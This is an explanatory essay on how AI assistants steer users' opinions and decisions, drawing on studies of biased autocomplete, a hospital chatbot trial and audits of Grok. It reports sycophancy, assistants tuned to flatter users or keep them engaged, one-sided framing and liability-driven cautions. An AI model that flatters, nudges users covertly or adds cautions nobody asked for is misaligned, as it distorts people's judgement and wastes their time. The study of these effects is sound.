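# How conversational AI subtly influences its users' reasoning, and what this does to productivity

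## What it means for an assistant to steer its users

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, gives advice and writes or edits text in response to requests in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are two of the most widely used, and the writing aids in email programs and social networks run on the same kind of model. People often consult an assistant while they are still making up their minds, so a small, consistent bias in its output can change what they think, what they choose or how they spend their time. Researchers have mostly studied the effect on opinions. They have rarely linked such bias to productivity (output of a given quality per hour of work), so most claims about that link are inferences.

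Suppose someone who mildly favours AI in schools drafts a post for a social network: "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students." The user then clicks a button that the network offers for improving posts. The new version opens with "Let's embrace the potential of AI" and closes with "revolutionize education for every student". It is livelier than the draft, so the user publishes it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) begins with this invented example, in which the button is modelled on one that LinkedIn offered for more than two years. The edited post contains no false statement and takes the same side as the draft, but it expresses much more enthusiasm than the user feels.

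An assistant steers its users when its output consistently pushes them towards one opinion, choice or use of time, whether or not anybody intended it. A single edit that makes a post slightly warmer than its draft is weak evidence of steering, because an unbiased editor would also make some posts slightly warmer and others slightly cooler. Steering is hard to spot from inside a single conversation because consistency only shows across many answers.

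Open persuasion also pushes users in one direction, as when a political campaign's chatbot argues for the campaign's candidate. But there the user can see that the chatbot is arguing and discount what it says. The person who wanted a tidier post had not asked for a view on schools and had less reason to be on guard.

Steering differs from ordinary error because it pushes users in a consistent direction. An assistant that overestimates how long some jobs take and underestimates others makes mistakes that roughly cancel out. But if its estimates are nearly always too short, and people plan their weeks around them, it is steering their plans.

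An assistant can steer its users without intending to and without giving them false beliefs. This distinguishes steering from deception, which usually means deliberately leading someone to believe something false. A health chatbot could list only genuine side effects of antibiotics and still turn patients away from them, because it attaches no comparable warning to a blood test. Steering is not always harmful. Doctors in many places prescribe too many antibiotics, so discouraging their use may benefit some patients.

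### Where a consistent lean comes from

A language model learns from text people have written, and it picks up the balance of attitudes in that text as well as the grammar. If enthusiastic posts outnumber hesitant ones, the model is more likely to write an enthusiastic sentence. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different developers leaned in largely similar directions, and they suggest overlapping internet training data as a possible reason.

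Developers then adjust the model with human ratings. Usually, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly. This training reinforces whatever the raters like. If they like hearing that they are right, the assistant will learn to agree too readily with its users, which researchers call sycophancy.

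Another source of steering is the written guidelines in which developers set out how their models should behave, often for reasons unrelated to changing anyone's mind. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, offered patients at a large public hospital in China a chatbot to consult before their appointments and examined the conversation logs. The chatbot attached a caution to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of Traditional Chinese Medicine. It recommended diagnostic tests without any caution 94.5% of the time.

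Chen and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to legal liability. A developer whose product recommends a harmful drug may be sued, whereas patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. OpenAI's published guidelines at the time of the experiment listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as an objective, and they instructed its models to give medical information but no definitive advice. The logs fit these guidelines well, but the evidence is circumstantial. Medical writing is full of warnings about drugs, and a model trained on it might show the same asymmetry without any guideline.

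The company that deploys an assistant can add its own instructions, which users normally do not see. On the social network X, for example, the assistant Grok explains posts to readers. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited this feature on posts about abortion and found that the context it gave supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. They traced the difference to one guideline that X had supplied. This is stronger evidence of a cause than the hospital study provides, although it does not show what X intended the guideline to do.

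A sponsor could supply instructions too. OpenAI now sells advertising inside ChatGPT, on its Free and Go plans only (Rijo, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, 2026). The business reached an annualised revenue of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch and has tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. Growth in personal use could increase ad sales further (Axios, *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads*, 2026). These figures establish a commercial motive but are not evidence that any advertiser has altered an answer.

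A company benefits from return visits if it makes its money from subscriptions or advertising. If its staff choose between two versions of an assistant by counting those visits, they will tend to keep the one that flatters users more, or that ends each answer with an offer to continue, even if none of them set out to flatter anyone.

Of these sources, only the sponsor's instruction requires someone who wants users to think or buy a particular thing. The others can bias an assistant as a by-product of caution, popularity or the contents of the internet. We therefore can't learn much about whether a product influences its users by asking whether the company meant it to.

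### Where in an answer a suggestion can act

A manager might ask an assistant how to reduce customer complaints. The answer might suggest new help-desk software, more staff training and a customer survey, but leave out repairing the product that people are complaining about. The selection of options matters most here because the manager can't see what was left out. They can weigh the software against the training, but nothing in the answer prompts them to think about the product.

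Order can matter as well, since a busy reader may stop at the first workable item. Wording can also matter, since the same program may be described as "established" or "conventional". In the hospital logs, the assistant's lean was mostly in wording of this sort, such as a caution attached to one kind of treatment but not another.

An answer can also steer through its default, meaning what happens if the user changes nothing. If the manager asks for a plan and the draft already includes the software, removing it takes more effort than keeping it. With the improved post, too, the user must do something extra to get the milder sentence back. Last, many answers end by offering a next step, which affects how people spend their time more directly than any other part of the answer that can steer them. If the assistant offers to draft an email to the software supplier, the manager can accept with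 one word and then spend the next half hour on procurement.

### How researchers measure influence

*Directional bias* is the average difference between an assistant's output and a neutral or faithful version. It measures the slant of the output rather than its effect on people, so researchers can calculate it without involving any readers. Tsirtsis and colleagues score the opinion in a text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). If a draft scores *x* and the edited version scores *y*, the bias of that edit is *y* − *x*, and the directional bias is the average over many edits. In a hypothetical case where drafts average 0.60 and the edited versions average 0.66, the directional bias is 0.06, or 6 points on a 100-point scale.

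Steering is easier to identify in editing than in advice, because the user's own draft serves as the standard. For advice, someone has to decide what a neutral chatbot would say, such as how often it would warn about antibiotics, and reasonable doctors could disagree.

The *persuasion effect* is the change that contact with the assistant causes in people's views or choices. To measure it, researchers must estimate the *counterfactual*, what the same people would have done without the assistant. They can't do this by comparing users with non-users. In the Chinese hospital, for example, the patients who used the chatbot were more often young, male, employed and visiting for the first time, and such patients might well have received different treatment even without it.

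Random assignment avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues ran a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits. They first randomly divided physicians into two groups. Among patients booking with physicians in the first group, they offered the chatbot to a random half and used the rest as the control group. Because chance decided who got the offer, the two sets of patients should have been alike on average in age, illness and everything else, so the offer most likely caused any later difference between them. Patients of physicians in the second group never got the chatbot. Chen and colleagues used these patients to check whether doctors who met chatbot users began to treat their other patients differently, and found no sign of that.

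About 87% of visits in the control group ended with a prescription. Offering the chatbot lowered that share by 4.6 percentage points (pp), to a little over 82%. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, and confusing it with a percentage change can be very misleading when the starting figure is low. Diagnostic testing, for example, rose by 2.7 pp from a base of 23%, so nearly 12% more visits included a test.

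Both results are *intent-to-treat effects*: they average over everyone who received the offer, including those who ignored it. Most did ignore it, since only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot. If the offer made no difference to the other 83%, then the whole effect came from the users, and dividing by the take-up rate recovers its size among them:

4.6 pp ÷ 0.17 ≈ 27 pp fewer prescriptions

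2.7 pp ÷ 0.17 ≈ 16 pp more tests

The smaller figures estimate what happens when the hospital offers a chatbot to everybody. The larger ones estimate the effect on people who choose to use a chatbot when offered one, and may not hold for patients who would need pushing. When an effect in this field looks surprisingly large or small, it is worth checking which of the two it is.

Chen and colleagues compared offering this chatbot with not offering it, so their estimates combine the effect of its lean with the effect of arriving better informed. Prescriptions and tests moved in the directions the chatbot's advice favoured, which suggests that the lean mattered. Isolating its effect would require a comparison with a second chatbot that was equally informative but more even in its warnings.

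### How many people use assistants, and for what

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and the company's related products had 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026. A month later, the chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That figure counts monthly users, as Rijo reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026), so it is not comparable with OpenAI's weekly count. Adding the two would also double-count people who use both.

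The public figures on how often people use ChatGPT are older. During 2025 people sent it over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. With about 700 million weekly users at the time, that comes to between three and four messages a day each. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of kinds of task is a running total, so it can only go up.

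The best evidence on what people ask for comes from OpenAI, which uses a language model to sort a sample of 1 million messages a month by topic. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the files that OpenAI released in October.

| Share of consumer ChatGPT requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness) | 26.1% | 28.1% |
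| Writing, including edits to the user's own text | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Related to work, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Requests for information make up about another fifth (Southern, *ChatGPT Data*, 2026). So advice has overtaken drafting as the main use, and health is a large part of it. Chen and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week.

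Work's share of ChatGPT requests fell to about one in three, but the number of users grew a great deal over the same period, so the fall does not mean that people now bring less work to ChatGPT. The sample also leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the figures probably understate business and technical use.

People mostly ask ChatGPT questions outside work, but at work they are more than twice as likely to have it produce something or carry out a task, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Yet when OpenAI sorted American work requests by the job activity they resembled, making decisions was the most common, at 21.6%, as Rijo reported in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026). Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of American work use within a year. A bias in which options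 an assistant presents, or in what order, can influence users more when they want advice or help with a decision than when they want a spreadsheet formula fixed.

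## The main views on how much it matters

People who study assistants disagree about how much a slight lean in the answers matters. Some hold that even a tiny influence has a large total effect when it reaches a billion people. Others reply that few people pay enough attention to politics to change their minds for long, or that assistants leave their users better informed than the sources they replaced. Still others worry less about which way the answers lean than about people getting into the habit of letting a machine think for them.

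### A small push on everyone

Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, studies writing aids that finish people's sentences. His team gave people biased suggestions for short essays on topics such as the death penalty, and the writers' own views moved towards the suggestions. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Naaman calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" and says "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to flip an election.

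About seven million people voted in Pennsylvania in 2024, so 20,000 is less than 0.3% of them. Donald Trump won the state in 2016 by about 44,000 votes. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so about 22,000 switches would have reversed that result, although Trump would still have won the presidency without the state.

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation, reaches a similar conclusion about AI editing tools on social networks. In the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, she calls them a "new and more subtle way of influencing opinions". Tsirtsis, Wachter and colleagues built a mathematical model of a social network in which an AI system edits what people post. In the model, the system acts like an "invisible neighbor", an extra acquaintance everyone shares, whose opinion never changes.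 It most strongly influences the people least attached to their own views.

The argument has four premises:

1. Ordinary help, such as an edit or a suggested sentence, moves users slightly towards the assistant's lean.
2. Users seldom notice this, so they don't correct for it.
3. Very many people use a handful of assistants, and these lean in similar directions.
4. Pushes in the same direction add up across a population, where pushes in different directions would cancel.

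It follows that a lean too small to matter to any one user can still change what a whole population believes or chooses.

The last two premises separate assistants from most human advisers. A family doctor or a newspaper editor may be far more biased than any assistant. But some doctors favor antibiotics and others dislike them, so their biases partly cancel out across a country, whereas nothing cancels out the bias of an assistant that everybody uses.

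At least one developer, Anthropic, accepts the reasoning. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave, warns that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views "could have an outsized effect on society".

Naaman also thinks people are already exposed enough for the effect to matter. "Autocomplete is everywhere now," he says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, and Gmail offers to write whole emails. Tsirtsis and colleagues also worry about professional and academic use. A journalist might learn about a topic from a biased explanation of a post, or a student might choose sources based on a skewed video summary. If the journalist then writes an article, the bias reaches readers who have never used the assistant.

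The fourth premise is the least secure. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated how a lean would spread through real networks but did not observe it spreading. They say that measuring the effect would take a large study of users on a working platform.

### Attention is scarce and minds are hard to change

A message changes a population only if people receive it and then accept it. The total effect is therefore a product:

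total change = people reached × average change in each person reached

Most research on persuasion measures how persuasive a message is, not how many people it reaches. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that exposure usually determines a message's total effect, because it varies much more than persuasiveness. Content with high exposure often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas a very persuasive message is rarely ten times as persuasive as an average one. If a chatbot is twice as persuasive as a video advertisement, but only a hundredth as many people will talk to it as see the advertisement, its total effect is one-fiftieth of the advertisement's.

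Ben Tappin, who has worked on several experiments with persuasive chatbots, argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that most people are busy and not very interested in politics. The typical experiment involves five to ten minutes of conversation about a political issue, and far fewer people would volunteer for that than would sit through a 30-second advertisement.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, put prices on the difference. (This is a separate team from the one that ran the hospital experiment.) They spent $199.74 on Facebook-style advertisements inviting people to talk with a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. With computing costs, each conversation came to $3.68. In their experiments, talking with a chatbot had raised support for a policy by about 5 pp a month later, which amounts to one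 new supporter for every 20 conversations:

$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74 per new supporter

The cost of winning a supporter fell to $53 when people were offered a dollar to take part. It would be $48 on Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money. The estimated cost through ordinary video advertisements was $100.

The chatbot looked cheaper, but it could not reach enough people. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would win about 5,500 supporters. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two messages. If half of all American adults saw it and responded at the same rate, the campaign would gain about 57,000 supporters nationwide. Pennsylvania has roughly 4% of the country's population, so its share would be about 2,200, roughly a ninth of the number Naaman has in mind.

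The prices are less reliable than the response rate. Chen, Kalla and colleagues assumed that an advertisement has only 1% of its experimental effect in daily life, while a chatbot keeps its full effect. The 1% came from the most pessimistic of the 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate was 14%, at which advertising would cost about $7 for each supporter gained.

Chatbots have also improved since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that models released during 2025 were more persuasive than campaign advertisements among people who saw one or the other. This raises only the second factor in the product.

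Even people who do pay attention are hard to persuade. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, point out that voters already have party loyalties, group attachments and interests when an election begins. New information tends to shift their views only a little, and rarely for long. Campaigns and their allies spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections, yet careful studies of political advertising keep finding effects close to zero.

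One view is that assistants will not move public opinion much, because mass influence requires both attention and lasting change, and most people give politics little attention and most persuasion produces little lasting change. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, but makes an exception for governments that control the development of AI and can build their preferred narratives into it.

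This argument is strongest for campaigns that have to attract an audience. A person who asks an assistant for help with a post is already giving it their attention. Chen, Kalla and Le worry that if people come to treat AI systems as authorities on elections, anyone who gains control of such a system will also gain its audience. Even if few requests to an assistant concern politics, many concern health, purchases or what to do next at work. On those subjects, scarcity of attention offers little protection, because the user has asked for the advice and wants to act on it.

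Simon and Altay doubt that a small effect would grow through repetition, citing a field experiment in which hundreds of advertisements per voter over eight months had minimal impact. They add that repeating a claim does not make it more believable to people who distrust its source. The second point is less reassuring about assistants, since people tend to consult the ones they trust.

The economist Tom Cunningham, who has worked at social media companies, offers a more general reply in *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023). Attitudes to religion, race and family size differ enormously between societies and generations, and migrants often keep theirs for decades after their economic circumstances change. Genes change too slowly to explain such differences. Cunningham therefore argues that people must absorb much of what they think from others and from the media, even though experiments keep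 finding that any one roommate or advertisement hardly matters. He reconciles the two by proposing that each influence is small but there are millions of them.

For this to work, he says, effects must last a long time, and influence must flow through many weak social ties and indirect channels, such as the attitudes implicit in entertainment. It also helps if attitudes follow the average of what a person encounters rather than the total. Suppose somebody's view of a political party matches the share of favourable items among the 1,000 things they have read or heard about it, and that share is 50%. One more favourable item would raise it to 50.05%, a change almost no experiment could detect. But if an assistant had supplied 250 of the 1,000 items, 60% of those were favourable, and the rest were evenly split, the person's view would stand at 52.5%.

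Cunningham was writing about peers and media in general, so applying the argument to AI assistants is an inference. That inference depends most on the effects lasting, which Simon and Altay deny.

### Better than what people had before

The philosopher Dan Williams is more hopeful. He says social media took power from experts and gave it to the crowd, whereas language models are "a technocratising force" that returns influence to experts (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Williams builds on the journalist Dylan Matthews's suggestion that these models are "epistemically converging", meaning that they bring people's views of reality closer together (Hvylya, *Philosopher Explained How LLMs Could Undo the Damage of a Decade*).

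An article quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* groups chatbots with radio and television, which were expensive to enter and favoured elites and experts. It contrasts these with the printing press and TikTok, which let many more people publish and so amplified radical voices. Williams thinks assistants improve on human experts in some ways. According to Hvylya's *LLMs as New Intelligence Bureaus*, they can answer one person's peculiar question at length and stay patient with doubters without talking down to them.

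The psychologist Tom Stafford welcomes the evidence that chatbots can change minds. In the experiments he reviews, the chatbots that gave the most facts and arguments persuaded best, while psychological tricks and personal targeting added little. He remarks in *Language models are persuasive* that "books are persuasive" too, and that people have been able to fill books with lies for thousands of years. He expects people persuaded by a model to meet opposing arguments as well, and to stop trusting a model that misleads them.

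The case for a net benefit, then, goes like this:

1. On most questions an assistant's answer is closer to the evidence than what the user would otherwise have read or heard.
2. When assistants do change minds, they mostly do so with facts and arguments.
3. They answer faster than a search or a colleague would.

So the typical user ends up better informed and with time to spare, even if the assistant leans a little.

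Williams and Stafford's arguments are about knowledge, so the premise about time needs separate evidence. A quick answer saves no time if the user spends the extra minutes checking it or following up a suggestion they did not need.

Williams concedes that expert opinion is often "biased and wrong", and that convergence could leave a society with fewer ideas. A critic in UnHerd doubts that convergence will happen, because assistants tend to be sycophantic. If an assistant agrees with every user, it will reinforce their differences instead of narrowing them.

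The second premise is also weaker than it sounds. Stafford notes that in one of the experiments the more persuasive models made more inaccurate claims, and that the inaccuracy did not affect how persuasive they were. The models were persuading people with claims that sounded factual, whether or not they were true. An assistant can also steer its users without saying anything false, so exposing falsehoods will not always correct a biased assistant in the way Stafford hopes.

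### Thinking less, whichever way the assistant leans

People who worry about dependence think the main harm is that users become worse at doing the work alone, and that removing bias from the assistant would not prevent this. For example, a manager might get a good, balanced plan from an unbiased assistant every morning and, after a year, be worse at making one without it.

Their argument starts from *cognitive offloading*, which means using a tool to do mental work one would otherwise do oneself. Reasoning is a skill that people maintain by using it. Assistants supply conclusions as well as facts, and because this is convenient, people hand over more and more of their reasoning. They conclude that people will gradually lose some of their ability to reason and decide unaided. That would also make people worse at noticing when an assistant's answers lean one way.

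Anthropic's researchers used software to classify 1.5 million of its users' conversations from one week in December 2025, according to the newsletter theslowai. The software searched for conversations that could distort users' view of reality, pull them away from their own values, or lead them to act in ways they otherwise would not have. Such conversations were rare, but Anthropic points out that even a very low rate affects many people when use is so widespread. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 10,000 such conversations a day.

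These cases mostly involved people who kept returning for guidance on personal, emotionally charged decisions. Anthropic found that such cases were becoming more common. Users tended to rate the exchanges well at the time but poorly once they seemed to have acted on them, so a user's satisfaction with an answer is poor evidence that it did them good.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argue that a group's creativity and collective intelligence depend on its members writing and reasoning differently from one another. If everyone takes their first idea from the same source, each person's work may improve while the group has fewer distinct ideas to choose from.

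People have long offloaded mental work to calculators, reference books and accountants, and have usually gained by it, which is a reason to worry less about relying on AI. An accountant's client who forgets how to fill in a tax return may have spent the time on something better. This argument is less convincing for judgement than for arithmetic, because somebody still has to judge whether the assistant's advice is good.

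People can worry about both dependence and steering. Naaman turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows where an idea came from, and Anthropic's guidelines for Claude mention both excessive dependence and the homogenisation of views. The remedies differ, however, because developers can reduce steering by making answers more balanced, while reducing dependence might require an assistant that sometimes asks the user for an answer instead of giving one.

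### Compared with what?

Anthropic's researchers could see what users did with Claude but not what they would have done without it. A user who made a bad decision after a long conversation might have made a worse one after a night of brooding instead. Tappin thinks much of the public debate about chatbots overlooks this problem.

He argues that an assistant has no fixed effect, because the effect depends as much on what the assistant is compared with (the counterfactual) as on the assistant itself. Changing the comparison can change the size of the effect, and can even turn a harm into a benefit. Medical researchers are used to this, since a new drug may beat a placebo and still do worse than the existing treatment.

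Tappin thinks the right comparison depends on the study's goal. If the goal is to learn how chatbot use affects individuals and society, the right comparison is with what people would otherwise be doing. A study that compares chatbots with something else may be excellent and still not answer that question.

His main example is a study of sycophancy in the journal *Science*. It concluded that flattering chatbots are harmful, partly because people who had discussed a quarrel with one were less willing to apologise than people who had used a less flattering version. In one of the experiments, researchers had told the less flattering version to treat the user's conduct as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The study also found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the humans were mostly internet strangers and advice columnists. Someone who has fallen out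 with a colleague is more likely to talk to a spouse or friend, who may well take their side more eagerly than a chatbot would.

People who explored crime rates or vaccine safety with ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who did no research, but there was no detectable difference in accuracy between them and people who searched the web.

Some experiments found that chatbots informed people at least as well as material from expert bodies such as the World Health Organization, but others found that they did worse. Professional fact-checkers also did better than an early version of ChatGPT. Tappin acknowledges that most of this research used models that were a year or two old, and newer ones might compare better.

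In political advertising, what would have happened without a chatbot depends on the campaign as well as the voter. The campaign might have reached the same person with an email, a video or a canvasser, or not at all. A chatbot looks very persuasive compared with no message, but less so compared with a written one. The usual alternative is an advertisement that is also full of spin, so even an inaccurate chatbot would not necessarily make political debate less truthful than it already is. Tappin would still like chatbots to be more truthful than those advertisements.

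He admits that the argument lacks a good record of what assistants are replacing. Browsing data miss whatever people do offline, and surveys rely on memory. Widespread use also changes the alternatives, since the friend someone would once have called may now be busy using a chatbot.

### Which comparison fits which question

Tappin's comparison is the right one for decisions about adoption. A hospital deciding whether to offer patients a chatbot, or a government deciding whether to ban one, should ask how people would fare without it. A chatbot with an obvious lean might still be worth having if patients would otherwise have no information at all.

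What people did before ChatGPT is only a rough guide to what they would do without it now, because the web has changed since 2021. Search engines have begun to put AI summaries above their results, and fewer readers click through to the websites underneath.

To make a design decision, a developer needs to compare two versions of the same assistant. Once the hospital has decided to offer a chatbot, its developer still has to choose how often it should warn about antibiotics and how often about tests. Patients will use the chatbot either way, so how they would have managed without one no longer matters. The *Science* study answers this kind of design question, since a developer can make a chatbot more or less flattering.

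A made-up example shows how the two comparisons fit together. Suppose that people choose the best treatment 60% of the time after a web search, 70% of the time with a biased assistant and 75% of the time with an even-handed one. The benefit of adopting the biased assistant then splits into two parts:

(70 − 60) = (75 − 60) + (70 − 75)

10 pp = 15 pp − 5 pp

Users gain 10 percentage points by switching from search to the assistant, so advocates of net benefit are right to recommend it. But users also lose 5 percentage points to the assistant's bias, and critics are right to complain about that loss even if users are better off overall. Similarly, a drug company could not defend a contaminated pill by showing that patients who took it did better than patients who took nothing.

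An assistant can also distort each person's opinion less than the influences it replaces, yet shift the average opinion more. Suppose that before assistants arrived, half of a country had friends who pushed their opinion on some issue up by 10 points, and the other half had friends who pushed it down by 10. Now everyone consults an assistant instead, and it pushes them all up by 2 points. Each person's opinion is less distorted than before, but the national average has moved up by 2 points because the old pushes cancelled out and the new ones don't. Tappin's comparison still applies here, as long as researchers add up the effects of the alternatives across the whole population and not just for the typical user.

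Claims about dependence have to be tested over a longer period. Someone who uses an assistant to write a report may finish sooner and write a better one than they would have alone. Any loss of ability would show only later, when they do a similar task without help.

### Where the views part

The argument from scale holds only if ordinary help, such as a routine edit or a suggested sentence, can change what people think. People already use assistants for this kind of help. If only chatbots instructed to persuade can change people's minds, the danger is much smaller, because few people willingly listen to them.

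People also disagree about whether users notice the influence. Stafford assumes that users will stop trusting a model that misleads them. Naaman's team warned people about the bias before or after they wrote, but he told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

How long the effects last matters to every side, but it doesn't settle the dispute on its own. Research on partisan media has the same difficulty. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues explain in *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025) that it would be reassuring if effects faded quickly, but not if repeated exposure made them build up. An assistant that somebody consults every day might renew an effect before it fades.

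Effects on individual users may or may not add up across a population, because people also argue with one another and hear from other sources. Stafford expects opposing influences to weaken each other. Tsirtsis and colleagues expect social networks to amplify a leaning that many users share.

Finally, the views differ on time and output. Advocates of net benefit expect people to get more done, while those who fear dependence expect some of the gain to disappear as skills weaken. Steering could also affect productivity in a way that opinion research would miss. An assistant that keeps proposing one more revision may take up a user's afternoon without changing their beliefs, so changes in opinion may not show how much time users lose.

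## Whether ordinary suggestions change opinions and decisions

People ask assistants to finish sentences, summarise reviews or explain symptoms without asking to be persuaded. Most experiments on these uses measure opinions or intentions a few minutes later, so they can detect an influence but don't show what people go on to do. The main exception is the hospital experiment by Chen and colleagues, which recorded what doctors prescribed.

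### Writing with a biased assistant

Earlier researchers had found that a biased writing aid could influence reviews of films and restaurants. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reported the first test on a public issue. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help. The others had an assistant that suggested text as they wrote and was set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Everyone then answered a survey about social media, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts.

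Both the posts and the survey answers moved towards the assistant's side. The survey result matters more, because a writer in a hurry may accept a sentence without quite believing it, which changes the post but not the writer's opinion. Jakesch and colleagues call the process latent persuasion. A model that produces some opinions more often than others influences what its users write, and therefore what other people read, without anyone composing a message for an audience.

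Many people have mixed feelings about social media, so their opinions on it may be easy to change. Several members of the same team, including Naaman, later tested more divisive subjects. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The researchers registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Participants wrote about issues such as standardised testing in schools, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* also lists fracking and genetically modified organisms. While participants typed, an assistant that the researchers had instructed to favour one side offered to complete their sentences.

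In the survey afterwards, people who had written with the assistant were closer to its position than people who had written without it. The shift was roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. That is about an eighth of the scale's range. The average doesn't show how the change was distributed. For example, half the writers might have moved by a full point, say from "unsure" to "somewhat agree", while the other half did not move.

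The shift appeared on both sides of the political divide. The essays shifted too, and most participants were unaware of the bias, as the team had reported in an earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*.

To test whether the assistant changed minds only by supplying arguments people had not thought of, Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave some participants similar arguments as a fixed list, with no suggestions while they typed. The list changed people's opinions less than the assistant did. So new information can't account for the whole effect, and something about receiving it while writing must add to it.

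Warning people about bias or misinformation, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. One possible reason is that a warning about misinformation prompts people to look for false statements, but a one-sided suggestion can be true, or an opinion that is neither true nor false. A general warning also leaves users to guess how much the assistant has influenced them, and so how much to correct for it.

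In both studies, the researchers deliberately biased the autocomplete. The experiments show that biased autocomplete can shift its users' opinions, but they don't measure how biased the autocomplete in an ordinary email program is. Participants also came from online panels and wrote about a subject they hadn't chosen. A person writing to their member of parliament about a cause they care about would probably be harder to persuade.

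### Why writing might move people more than reading

One possible reason suggestions change opinions is their timing. Someone writing alone has to search their memory for the next reason, and what they find will usually fit what they already think. An assistant shows them a reason before they have searched far, so they judge a thought instead of producing one. The title of *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how co-writing with AI changes the way people engage with ideas, describes such a writer well.

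Repetition may add to this. A reader can skim a list of arguments once, but a writer using autocomplete sees a new suggestion every sentence or two and has to consider what each one says, at least briefly, to decide whether to accept it.

People may also persuade themselves. Psychologists have long found that arguing for a position tends to make people favour it more, especially when they feel they chose to argue for it. A writer who accepts a suggestion has chosen it, put it under their own name and perhaps spent the next two sentences defending it, so they have less reason to see the idea as someone else's than if they had read it in a newspaper.

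Scientific American reports that the shift appeared even among people who used none of the suggested text, so self-persuasion is unlikely to be the whole explanation. These people might still have taken up a suggested idea in their own words, or argued less firmly against a position that kept appearing on the screen.

That finding is weaker evidence than the main result because participants chose whether to accept the assistant's text, whereas the researchers randomly assigned who got the assistant. Participants who rejected all its suggestions may have been more confident writers or may have disagreed with the assistant from the start, so they are not directly comparable with the whole control group.

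The comparison with the list doesn't isolate the cause either, because the assistant's suggestions came one at a time, when users needed them, and with an option to accept. Researchers could test the effect of accepting separately by showing a third group the same suggestions at the same moments without that option. If that group were influenced as much as the group that could accept them, timing would matter more than ownership.

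### What a survey answer reveals about belief

A person who has just written 200 words in favour of standardised tests may give a favourable answer in the next questionnaire without having changed their mind. They may want to appear consistent, and the arguments they just wrote are fresher in their memory than the opposing ones. On a subject they rarely think about, such as fracking, they may have had no settled view and so make up an answer from whatever comes to mind.

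The list reduces the second worry, because it also left arguments fresh in people's memories but changed their opinions less. It does little to address the desire for consistency, because more of the people who wrote with the assistant had produced an essay on its side that they might want to be consistent with.

A temporary shift in opinion can have lasting results if the person acts before it fades, for example by publishing a post, signing a petition or sending an email within minutes. It can affect a vote or other choice made weeks later only if it lasts that long, which an immediate survey cannot establish.

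### Reading a chatbot's account of history

Experiments in which researchers build a bias into an assistant don't show whether ordinary products are biased enough to matter. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested the bias a model already has, though they had people read rather than write. Daniel Karell, a sociologist at Yale, told PsyPost that the team wanted to know what happens when people get into the habit of asking a chatbot about the world (*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*).

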